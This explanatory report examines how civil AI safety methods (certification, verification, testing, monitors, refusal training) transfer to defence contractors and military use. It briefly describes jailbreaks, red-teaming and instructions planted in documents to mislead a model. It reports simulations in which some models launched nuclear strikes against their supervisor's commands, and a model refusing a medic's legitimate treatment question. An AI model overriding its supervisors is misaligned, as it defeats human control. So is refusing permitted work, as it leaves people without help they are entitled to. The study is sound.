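# Generative AI safety research developed with defence contractors: the dual-use problem

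## The question and the terms it uses

In June 2026 the French research institute SystemX launched a four-year project on trust in generative AI. Its partners include the warship builder Naval Group, the aircraft-engine maker Safran and the electronics company Thales. All three supply armed forces, but the test cases in SystemX's announcement, *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026), come from air traffic and ship routing.

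Generative AI means models that produce text, images, code or plans, such as large language models. Their makers cannot fully predict how they will fail, and operators of aircraft or power stations want to know how often a model fails, and with what result, before installing it. Companies that build critical systems have long experience with such questions. Many are also defence contractors, meaning companies that sell weapons, military systems or military services to governments, whatever else they sell. Defence contractors therefore join civil consortia (joint research programmes with civil aims) and help to work out how to make AI dependable.

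This raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether transfer happens, meaning that a method, tool, trained component, person or standard moves from a civil project to a military one. Researchers can partly answer this from contracts, publications and author lists. The second is whether transfer matters. That depends on the counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what the military programme has and what it would have had without the civil project, and on a moral judgement about the military use. Transfer might be routine and change almost nothing, because the contractor would have developed the same test method a year later with its own money. A person who believes that more reliable weapons kill fewer bystanders may welcome a transfer that someone else wants to stop.

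### Terms, with one example

Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and fail rarely, visibly and harmlessly. Much of it continues older engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) compares the field's concerns with those of aviation and nuclear power, and traces its use of formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) back to the checking of ordinary software and hardware. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI laboratories now use the word "safety" differently. An engineer in a safety-critical field asks whether a particular system is dependable enough for a particular job, whereas the laboratories propose broad evaluations of a model's capabilities. An evaluation showing that a model is no help to someone building a bioweapon, for example, doesn't measure how often the model misreads a radar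 report.

A language model can answer questions about flight records, as the chatbot in the French project does. An analyst might ask how many flights diverted to Lyon because of fog in January 2024. The model turns the question into a database search, reads the rows that come back and writes a sentence with a number in it.

An AI system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which it should work. For a system that answers questions about flights, the domain might be questions in French or English about flights that its database covers. A question about tomorrow's weather falls outside this domain, and a good system declines it. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026), a white paper on civil and military systems, treats defining the domain as a crucial step. Engineers can validate a system only for its intended use, and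 an algorithm's reliability depends on how completely they have described the conditions it will meet, especially rare events.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or chosen by an adversary. For the flight model, a noisy input might be a misspelt airport code. An adversary might type an instruction into a record's remarks field telling the model to leave out one airline's delays. Civil and military documents define robustness in much the same way. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex to a European Defence Agency white paper, takes its definition from a civil ISO standard: the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security, uses the wording "a variety of circumstances, including outside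 intended operating conditions".

Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. Suppose the specification requires every number in an answer to match the records, and testers ask the model 3,000 questions with known answers and find no mismatch. If those questions are a random sample of what users will ask, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model errs in fewer than about one in 1,000 answers, because a model that erred exactly that often would pass all 3,000 with probability 0.999^3000, about 5 per cent. The claim holds only for those users and records, so an air force that adopted the model for its maintenance logs could reuse the method but would have to repeat the test with its own questions and records.

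Validation means showing that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. The flight model could pass all of those tests and still give scheduled departure times to accident investigators who need the actual ones. Engineers differ on what counts as validation. At Thales, validating a machine-learning component consists mainly of checking that its requirements are correct and complete.

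Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use. For the flight model, it might consist of the test results, a list of known failures and an argument that the failures are tolerable in a monthly traffic report, though perhaps not in an accident inquiry. The Thales white paper divides assurance between design time and runtime, when the system is operating. A runtime monitor checks for anomalies and responds by raising an alert, switching to a backup or reducing the system's functions. For the flight model, a separate program could repeat each database search and withhold any answer whose number didn't match the result.

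### Four forms of joint work

In the French project, the defence contractors are members of the consortium. Their engineers try out methods alongside academic partners and can pick up know-how that is never published. Two of the partners, Naval Group and Thales, also work together on defence. Early in 2026 Naval Group took a stake in cortAIx France, Thales's accelerator for AI in critical systems, which Naval Group's *[Interview] cortAIx* presents as a "team France" for defence AI. Doing civil and military work in the same organisation makes transfer easy, but does not show that any has happened.

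A defence agency may instead fund research that others carry out. IAPS's *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption*, a think tank's submission to the Pentagon, recommended that the armed services' laboratories and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invest in tools for testing and verifying large general-purpose models, because industry neglects such tools. NSPM-11 has since ordered US national security agencies to prioritise research on AI reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. A private foundation may also fund work that involves the defence sector. Open Philanthropy supported a project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, the project deals directly with Pentagon officials and the defence industry on how to test military AI.

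An AI laboratory can sell its model directly to the armed forces, without a contractor. Whatever the laboratory did to make the model dependable for civil customers carries over to the military, but its limits on use may not. The Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

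The loosest form needs no collaboration, because a defence contractor can simply read and use what others have published. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) states that many of the autonomous weapons now in service rely on models and tools from civilian research. The Thales white paper documents the reuse of a method. It reproduces a development cycle from Confiance.ai, the civil French programme that preceded the 2026 project, and offers it for aeronautics, defence and security together. Thales concedes that the full cycle takes too long for updates as urgent as those in one of the paper's military examples, where software has to recognise tanks that an enemy has covered with vegetation overnight.

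Thales was a founding member of Confiance.ai, so one company can be both a consortium member and a user of the published results. Fateh Kaakai and Michel Barreteau, who co-wrote the Thales paper, also contributed to *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, the European Defence Agency white paper by Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues.

### From office work to weapons

"Military use" ranges from administrative work to killing, so two narrower terms are useful. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Military autonomy is the ability of a military system to select or carry out actions without a person directing each one.

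| Use | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Sorts, summarises or labels documents | Uses or corrects the result |
| Decision support | Combines reports and proposes courses of action | Decides |
| Target recommendation | Suggests targets, or picks one and waits | Chooses or approves before any attack |
| Supervised engagement | Selects and attacks targets | Watches and can abort |
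| Engagement alone | Selects and attacks targets according to goals set in advance | Nothing further after activation |

*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports an office use of AI, an October 2026 pilot in which AI helps run the Pentagon's classification of documents. The last three rows of the table follow the TAID annex, which sets out five levels of weapon autonomy, from a human selecting and attacking every target to a program that needs no human after launch.

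American policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* quotes the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

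Weapons that select and attack targets on their own already exist. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, and Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. But how autonomous a weapon is often depends as much on its user's choices as on its engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as supervised by an operator who can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to attack. Different settings and orders could move the same drone from target recommendation to supervised engagement.

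Language models enter this scale at the office end. Given other records, the flight-record system could show a quartermaster which spare parts are running short, or an intelligence officer where a certain type of vehicle has appeared. The officer could easily go on to ask which of those vehicles to strike first. Many of the test methods would carry over from one job to the next. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a language model could be part of a weapon even if it didn't steer a drone.

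### Two senses of dual use

In export control and EU research funding, "dual use" means usable for both civil and military purposes. The program that checks the flight model's numbers against the database is dual use in this civil-military sense, because an air force could run it on maintenance logs. In life-science research policy, "dual use" means intended for good but open to harmful misuse. An example of this benefit-harm sense is an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily so that vaccine makers can prepare for it.

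Military use and misuse do not always go together. The number-checking program has an obvious military use, but it is hard to think of a crime it would help with. In contrast, *Position* (2026) argues that alignment methods, which shape a model's behaviour to fit its developers' intentions, are already used for censorship and manipulation. For example, a ministry that trains a public chatbot to keep silent about a protest misuses such a method against its own citizens, without needing to involve the army.

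Techniques can rank in opposite orders under the two senses of dual use. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since they give whoever holds a model fine control over its behaviour, and suggests robustness research as a good candidate for reducing that tradeoff. Robustness raises much more concern in the civil-military sense, because NSPM-11 requires it of every AI system that US national security agencies adopt. A researcher who chose robustness to avoid misuse would still be working on a property that armed forces explicitly ask for.

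### Why safety research is an unusual case

Most worries about dual use concern new capabilities of a device or method, but safety research may not add any. The flight model gives the same answers after its 3,000 test questions as it did before, and the only change is that someone now knows how often those answers are wrong.

For a military buyer that knowledge can be decisive, because the rules require evidence before a system can be used. The American directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already required rigorous verification and validation. According to a summary by the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, the 2023 version requires a weapon to have demonstrated its reliability "under realistic conditions". The TAID annex describes certification as a precondition for releasing a system into operation. The Arms Control Association reports that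 a draft defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026, would add criteria for verification, validation and testing, and would require evidence that systems hold up against adaptive adversaries.

A method that produces such evidence could therefore allow the use of a weapon whose capabilities have not changed. This is an inference from the rules, not a documented event, and critics build on it when they argue that assurance increases use. Just Security lends the inference some support, noting that policies of restraint often derive from remaining technical limitations, such as vulnerability to hacking and unforeseen interactions with the environment. Research that removes those limitations would also remove a reason for restraint.

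But buyers do not always insist on the evidence. The Senate draft would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of these checks, but that office faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds, and a military that does little testing has less need for assurance research. Some safety research also improves capability. For example, a recogniser that withstands camouflage finds more tanks.

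Military buyers do not want some kinds of safety work. The paragraph of NSPM-11 that calls for reliable and robust systems also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. The contract changes that Anthropic rejected also concerned limits on what the customer may do. Military buyers are most likely to want safety research that makes a model dependable for whoever runs it, and none may want a method for teaching a model to refuse certain orders.

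## Which safety techniques work in military systems, and why

A civil project on safe AI can produce four kinds of thing that a military programme might use. A method is a way of working, such as a procedure for estimating how often a model errs. A tool is software that carries out a method. A trained component is a model, or part of one, that learned its behaviour from data. Evidence is a finding about one system, such as a test report or a proof. One would expect methods to carry over easily, since they are general, and evidence hardly at all, since it concerns one system in one setting. Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, for example, describes a company development cycle that covers both pilot assistance in fighter aircraft and hospital dialysis equipment. How far this expectation holds depends on how each technique works.

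### Randomised smoothing

Image recognisers can fail when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Training a model on known attacks helps, but a new attack may still succeed. A robustness certificate provides a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a stated size can change the answer. Engineers measure the size of an alteration by putting pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

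Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a certificate. Engineers make many copies of a picture, add random noise to each (it looks like static on an old television), run the classifier on every copy and take the commonest answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the share of copies that get the commonest answer, and pB the share that get the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the commonest answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than

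R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Ninety per cent of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, and 10 per cent lies below −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is therefore 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker could alter one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 16 levels each, without changing the answer.

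When an attacker alters the picture, the cloud of noisy copies shifts, but the old and new clouds overlap. For their proof, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most accuracy under a given shift while still labelling 90 per cent of the original copies correctly. For that classifier, a shift of 0.5 cuts the share of correct copies from 90 to 61 per cent and a shift of 0.64 cuts it to 50 per cent, so these figures are minimums for any classifier that starts at 90 per cent.

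The theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier or its purpose, so the calculation is the same whether it identifies road signs or tanks.

The amount of computation matters more to a military user. Engineers have to estimate pA by sampling, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, with a generative model that removed the noise from each copy before the classifier processed it. Certifying every frame of a drone's video at 30 frames a second would mean processing 300,000 copies a second. Engineers would more plausibly certify a set of test pictures in advance, but those certificates would not cover the pictures the drone later takes.

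*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by using a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, so the radius can be calculated directly from the top answer's lead over its rivals. The version with two billion parameters was provably right for 22.4 per cent of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at a radius of 1, up from 14.2 per cent for an earlier network of the same type. Smoothing had reached 37 per cent at that radius in 2019, though its guarantee carries a small chance of error. The guarantee in *LipNeXt* comes with a large loss of accuracy, as the network was right for only 41 per cent of unaltered pictures.

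Armed forces also face much larger alterations. If an enemy's paint on a vehicle changes 2,500 pixels by 100 brightness levels each, the size of the alteration is √2,500 × 100/255, or about 20, which is about thirty times the radius in the worked example. Such a certificate protects against faint tampering with image data, but not against the use of fresh vegetation to cover tanks, as described in Thales's white paper, even though the method carries over to military systems unchanged.

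### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification can cover larger regions of input than testing, which checks individual points. It proves properties of the form "for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) meets the condition P".

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verification tool, lists ten properties for these networks. One is that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching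 from the left. Engineers had earlier run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in an encounter that fell between the simulated ones.

A verification tool searches for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, engineers have a concrete failure to study, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds. The search is difficult because there are so many cases. Each neuron in these networks passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero, so it has two modes, and 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations of modes, a number with 91 digits.

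Tools avoid most of these cases by calculating ranges. For example, if a neuron receives a − b, where a is between 2 and 3 and b is between 0 and 1, the difference is between 1 and 3. The neuron is therefore always on, and the tool can ignore its other mode. If b could be as large as 4, the difference might be negative, and the tool would split the region into smaller pieces and try again.

In 2017, checking one property of one network could take 50 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winning tool also settled all 18 queries about an image network with 138 million parameters.

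Those image queries cover much less, however, only small changes to particular pixels in one known picture, because nobody can write down "every picture of a lorry" as a set of number ranges. Generative models partly solve this problem. One group of queries tested a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. Earlier researchers had joined this network to a generator that draws the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Tools could then check ranges of those four numbers, and nine tools settled all 60 queries, 59 of them with proofs. The proofs cover only views that the generator can draw, and an enemy has good reason to create others, for example by spreading a tarpaulin across the taxiway.

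The US Air Force and DARPA helped fund the work behind the competition, alongside civil science agencies. A military user can use the same tools on its own network by writing a different property. For a drone that follows a vehicle, the property might be "if the vehicle is ahead and to the left, never turn right". A proof about one network doesn't apply to another, but this hardly matters for small control networks, because an engineer with the tool can produce a new proof in minutes. Deciding which properties the system needs takes much longer and depends on the mission.

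Users also have to trust that the tool's answers are correct. The fourth-placed entry in the 2026 competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Test counts and an enemy who adapts

Where nobody can state a provable property, engineers count failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1 per cent, as in the flight-record example. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound only to about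 0.16 per cent.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble use. If they differ only in how often each condition occurs, engineers can correct for it. Suppose a recogniser fails on 0.1 per cent of clear pictures and 2 per cent of foggy ones. A civil operator with fog on one day in ten can expect failures on 0.29 per cent of pictures. A navy with fog on four days in ten can calculate its own figure, 0.86 per cent, from the same two rates without running a new test, provided that its fog and its ships look like those in the civil pictures.

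Safety techniques often do not work in military systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning fits the model to European conditions, so the weapon may perform badly in the tropics even though its training data included tropical terrain.

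An enemy who adapts causes a worse problem than unfamiliar terrain. A recogniser might fail on one picture in 10,000, always because of the same pattern of shadow. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random tests, and if it passes, the testers will correctly report a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. If the enemy then discovers the pattern and paints it on one vehicle in five, the failure rate rises to 20 per cent, 200 times the reported bound, even though the model hasn't changed.

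The failures also stop being independent. A second look at the same vehicle would probably correct a chance error, but an error caused by the paint will recur on the second look and on every other drone in the fleet, because they all run the same model.

Armed forces can hire people to play the enemy and count how often they succeed. The 3/n bound then applies only to attacks like theirs, and it no longer holds when the real enemy tries something different. No fixed number of trials removes this limit, so testing has to continue for as long as the system is in service. Civil operators with adversaries, such as banks that fight fraud, face the same problem, so a military tester may learn more from a civil project on fraud than from one on weather.

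### Monitors and the limits of the design domain

Since tests cannot cover everything, engineers add run-time monitors, which check whether a system is still inside its operational design domain. Engineers first define the domain as conditions that a program can measure. For a drone's camera, these might be daylight, a working position signal and an altitude between 50 and 300 metres.

Some conditions, such as whether a scene resembles the training pictures, have no simple gauge, so engineers calculate a strangeness score. This can be, for example, the distance between the network's internal description of the new picture and its descriptions of the nearest training pictures. They score several thousand normal pictures and set the alarm at a level that 99 per cent of them stay below. The false alarm rate is then 1 per cent, or 36 an hour if the monitor checks once a second. When the alarm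 sounds, a civil system typically takes a harmless action, such as slowing down, landing or handing control to a person.

War makes this design harder to rely on in two ways. Conditions outside the domain become common, and Thales names jammed communications among the constraints on AI in critical systems. The enemy can also exploit the harmless response. If a drone flies home whenever it loses its position signal, the enemy can drive it away by jamming the signal, and a drone that lands may be captured. An armed force might therefore set the alarm at the level that 99.9 per cent of normal pictures stay below. That would cut false alarms to about four an hour, but the alarm would miss more of the strange pictures.

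The program that scores how unfamiliar an input is can be reused in military systems, but the alarm level and the response need redesign. One possible response for a weapon, withholding the attack when the scene looks unfamiliar, does resemble the civil response. The drawback is a missed target, and a commander may judge how much that matters differently from the engineer who set the alarm level.

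Regulators set some of the limits on a design domain. Thales treats the choice of which functions to give to AI as the first layer of safety, and points out that flight controls in commercial aircraft contain no AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency doesn't currently envisage AI in the most critical functions. Its rules generally don't cover military aircraft, so an air force that adopts the Thales process has to decide for itself which functions are too critical for AI.

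### Language models

Smoothing and formal proof both rely on numerical inputs that can be varied slightly. Text has no equivalent of a slight change in brightness. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) makes this point about smoothing and adds that an application's fixed instructions must stay intact. Its method therefore removes random pieces of the input instead of adding noise.

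Such schemes are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. An earlier scheme, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the chance that at least half of N copies defeat the attack as the sum of C(N,t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t) over every t from N/2, rounded up, to N, where α is the probability that each altered copy defeats it. Voting helps only when most altered copies already defeat the attack. With nine copies, the chance is 98 per cent if α = 0.8 and 27 per cent if α = 0.4.

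The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the next attack resembles the known ones, so it has the same weakness as ordinary testing, which an enemy can exploit by adapting. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a defence that works on any language model, even without access to its internals, so a contractor could add it to a model it had bought. Armed forces could use it against instructions that an enemy plants in documents it expects them to capture and feed to a model.

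Proving properties of a language model is difficult because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, a message of only ten fragments can take about 10^47 forms. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every one. Proof becomes practical when a compact rule describes the permitted inputs. A report form with a few permitted entries in each field might qualify. Military staffs fill in many such forms, so this limit could affect them less than it affects the makers of a public chatbot.

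Engineers can also verify a small filter that sits in front of a large model. In the 2026 competition, one group of queries concerned two small networks, one to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and the other to recognise medical questions. Another model had turned each sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space, and the tools checked every point in a box drawn around them. Of 1,080 boxes, the tools produced a proof for 418 and a counterexample for 662. Each counterexample is a point in that space and may not correspond to any real sentence.

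Developers rely on five less formal techniques for the large models themselves. Each also works in military systems until someone has to decide what counts as a good answer.

Red-teaming is an organised search for failures in which testers, or other models, try to bring about a forbidden result, record what worked and try again after the developers have made repairs. If 6 of 200 attempts succeed, the 3 per cent success rate reflects the testers' skill and is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet the failure. A civil red team might try to obtain instructions for making a poison, while a military one would be more interested in whether a planted sentence makes the model leave an enemy unit out of a summary. Many of the same attack techniques would serve both teams, but they would grade the results by different rules. The record of successful attacks is also dual use in the benefit-harm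 sense, since it helps anyone who wants to repeat them.

To measure how often a model makes false statements, evaluators split its answer into single claims and check each against a reference. An answer with 50 claims might contain 46 that the reference supports, three that it contradicts and one that nobody can check. This works well when the reference is reliable, such as a flight database. In intelligence work, the reference is a set of reports, some of which the enemy may have written to mislead. Evaluators can still measure whether a summary is faithful to those reports, but they may not learn whether it is true until long after a decision has been made. A high faithfulness score could also give a false report more credit than it deserves.

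Uncertainty estimates help a user judge when to doubt an answer. Conformal prediction is a rigorous way to produce them, and a team in the verification competition used it on networks too large for exact proof. Suppose a model estimates when ships will arrive. Engineers collect 99 past estimates, sort them by the size of the error and find that the 90th smallest error is 12 hours. If the next ship is like the others, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it is at most 12 hours. The engineers can then add "plus or minus 12 hours" to each estimate. They don't need to know how the model works, and an army could already apply the method to supply convoys. The method fails once an enemy starts to attack the convoys, because the next convoy is no longer like the earlier ones.

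Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, but its findings often concern a single input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such findings, with a mathematical guarantee, to a neighbourhood of similar inputs, such as five paraphrases of one sentence. It does this for models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are far smaller than those armed forces now buy. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that interpretability has not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts. Military buyers have a particular reason to want it, because inspecting a model's internals might reveal hidden behaviour planted by its supplier or a spy. Such a method would also make it easier to enforce NSPM-11's demand that no company be able to disable a system. At present, buyers mostly have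 to rely on contracts and tests.

### Refusal training

Refusal training requires developers to decide what a model may be used for. They write a policy on which requests the model should decline, collect examples of requests it should answer and requests it should decline, and train it to follow the policy. They then measure how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it declines harmless ones.

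Both measurements depend on whose policy is applied. Suppose staff officers send a civilian model 1,000 requests, 50 of them about choosing targets, and the model declines those 50 and answers the rest well. It has made no errors under the developer's policy, but 50 under the armed force's, an error rate of 5 per cent. A smaller conflict could arise if the model refuses to tell a military medic how to treat nerve-agent poisoning because the question resembles one about using the agent.

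Refusal training is also useful to armed forces, which want a model to decline some requests, such as a question about classified plans from someone without clearance or an order that breaks the rules of engagement. The same training can teach these refusals with different examples. Armed forces also need a model to stay within its limits when it acts by itself. Help Net Security describes simulations with models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, in which some models launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. Training a model to respect prohibitions is a safety measure for both armed forces and software companies, though they disagree about who should write the prohibitions.

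A civil model with its refusals intact has its developer's policy trained into it, but the published method for training refusals doesn't include any policy. A laboratory that wants its limits to still apply after a sale has to keep control of the model or write the limits into the contract, because publishing good research on refusals won't keep those limits in place.

### How well each product transfers

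| Product | Example | What a military user can take over | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The smoothing formula, the 3/n bound | The whole procedure | The choice of threats, properties and responses |
| Tool | A neural-network verifier | The software, if the licence allows | The specification files and the checks on the tool |
| Trained component | A noise remover, a model with refusals | The component, where inputs and rules match | Training for other sensors or other rules |
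| Evidence | Proofs, failure rates, records of attacks | Proofs and known failures of an unchanged component | Failure rates in the new conditions |

Methods transfer easily in that a contractor can read a published formula and apply it the same day. Choosing the inputs, threats and responses to use with it takes longer, and the formula doesn't help with those choices.

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List that finished third in 2026, is closed-source and free only for academic research, while the winning tool's code is public. Such licence restrictions may soon matter less, because tools are becoming quicker to build. Two people at Stony Brook University had the AI system Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a combination of mostly known techniques. A defence contractor that lost access to a civil verifier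 could probably build a replacement the same way, so access to such a tool now saves it perhaps a few months of work. The published techniques and shared test problems that made Vibecheck possible would be harder to replace.

The amount of adaptation needed for military use varies most among trained components. A noise remover trained on ordinary photographs will need retraining before it can clean up thermal images. A general language model needs much less adaptation, since military staff also write in ordinary language.

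Some safety evidence still holds when a system moves to a military setting. A measured failure rate may no longer apply, because it depends on how often each situation arises. A proof doesn't depend on frequency, so if an air force installs the 45 ACAS Xu networks unchanged, every proof about them still holds and the verification carries over. The proofs may be of little use, however, if the networks' proven behaviour doesn't suit the new task, which is a question of validation. For example, two drones in close formation are always near each other, so networks that provably advise a turn away from nearby aircraft would keep advising them to turn apart.

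Evidence that a system fails also transfers to military use better than evidence that it works. A counterexample found in a civil laboratory applies to any system that contains the same network, whereas 3,000 civil tests without a failure may show little about how the system will perform against an enemy. A military programme could therefore learn a good deal from a civil partner's list of failures. But companies tend to publish their successes, and failures such as an alarm that sounded too often or a property that turned out to be the wrong one are more likely to be remembered only by the engineers who worked on them, including any from a contractor in the consortium.

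## The French trustworthy AI programme and its defence members

Confiance.ai, the French programme whose development cycle Thales reproduced in its white paper, had thirteen founding members. At least four sell to armed forces: Airbus, Naval Group, Safran and Thales. The other companies were Air Liquide, which makes industrial gases, the IT firms Atos and Sopra Steria, the carmaker Renault and the car-parts maker Valeo. The research members were the atomic energy commission CEA, the computer science institute Inria and two technology institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and SystemX. SystemX ran the programme.

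Work began in January 2021 at Saclay, near Paris, and in Toulouse. The government counted more than 300 full-time equivalents. The budget was 45 million euros, or about 150,000 euros per full-time equivalent. That is roughly what an engineer costs for one year, so the government's count probably means 300 person-years spread over four years rather than 300 people at once.

### Who paid, and on what conditions

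The budget figure comes from the government's launch statement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), in which the transport minister put the state's share at 30 million euros. The programme's call for academic partners, *Appel a manifestation d’interet* (2020), says that companies and research bodies would also contribute, which presumably made up the other 15 million. The state may have paid less than the minister said, because the call gives the same 30 million as funding for a wider "Grand Défi" (grand challenge) on AI, and Confiance.ai was only one of its three pillars.

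Neither the call nor the launch statement restricts the work to civil uses. The call offered academics the chance to test their methods on critical applications, notably in energy, transport, and defence or security. The launch statement lists defence and maritime uses among the first sectors of application, along with cars, aircraft and energy. The funding contract, which neither document reproduces, could contain a restriction, but that would contradict what the government had announced.

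Confiance.ai was therefore only loosely a civil programme. An innovation budget paid for it, and most of its published test cases are civil, but the state openly expected defence companies to use the results. The EU's main research fund, by contrast, requires a focus on civil applications. The French state's finances also linked civil research to defence. PRISSMA's *Funding* describes the ten-billion-euro fund behind the Grands Défis, which the state endowed partly with shares in Thales.

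The call also set the terms for academics, who could receive up to 20 per cent of the budget. A laboratory that carried out a short study could recover all of its marginal costs or half of its full costs, depending on its legal status. For a doctoral thesis, SystemX could employ the student and pay the laboratory for supervision. Representatives of the programme's partners made the first selection of proposals. The industrial partners then met the chosen laboratories to refine the test cases and settle the thesis topics, so the defence contractors had a say in which academic work went ahead. They were open about their involvement, and the call names all the members, including Naval Group and Thales.

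### A development cycle in the shape of a W

The partners released their method and a catalogue of software in March 2024. The method covers the whole life of an AI component, from the first statement of need to maintenance.

Engineers traditionally draw the development of a critical system as a V. Down the left side, they turn a need into requirements and then a design, and up the right side, they test each level of the result against the matching requirement. The Confiance.ai cycle joins two Vs into a W because a trained model needs testing twice. In the first V, as Thales describes it, engineers write the model's requirements and define its operational design domain. They base the domain on both what the whole system has to do and the data they have. They then prepare the data, train the model and verify it on ordinary computers. In the second V, they install the finished model on the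 hardware that will run it, repeat the tests and measure speed, memory and power consumption.

A model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs might get 97 per cent of them right on a computing cluster but only 94 per cent on the aircraft's processor, which rounds numbers more coarsely and can change borderline answers. The evidence from the first V would then no longer apply to the product. The aircraft's processor may also need two seconds for a picture that the cluster handled in a fifth of a second, and in that time an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second travels 400 metres.

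The method also includes a way to score trust. Thales concedes that trustworthiness has no units and can't strictly be measured. Confiance.ai's researchers therefore broke it down into attributes such as accuracy and robustness, chose indicators for each and worked out how to combine them. The user decides which attributes matter. Suppose detector A scores 90 for accuracy and 40 for robustness, while detector B scores 75 and 80. A factory that gives accuracy four fifths of the weight would rate A at 80 and B at 76. An air force that expects camouflage might weight the two equally, and would rate A at 65 and B at 77.5. The air force could use the same scoring method as the factory without modifying it, even though it would prefer a different detector.

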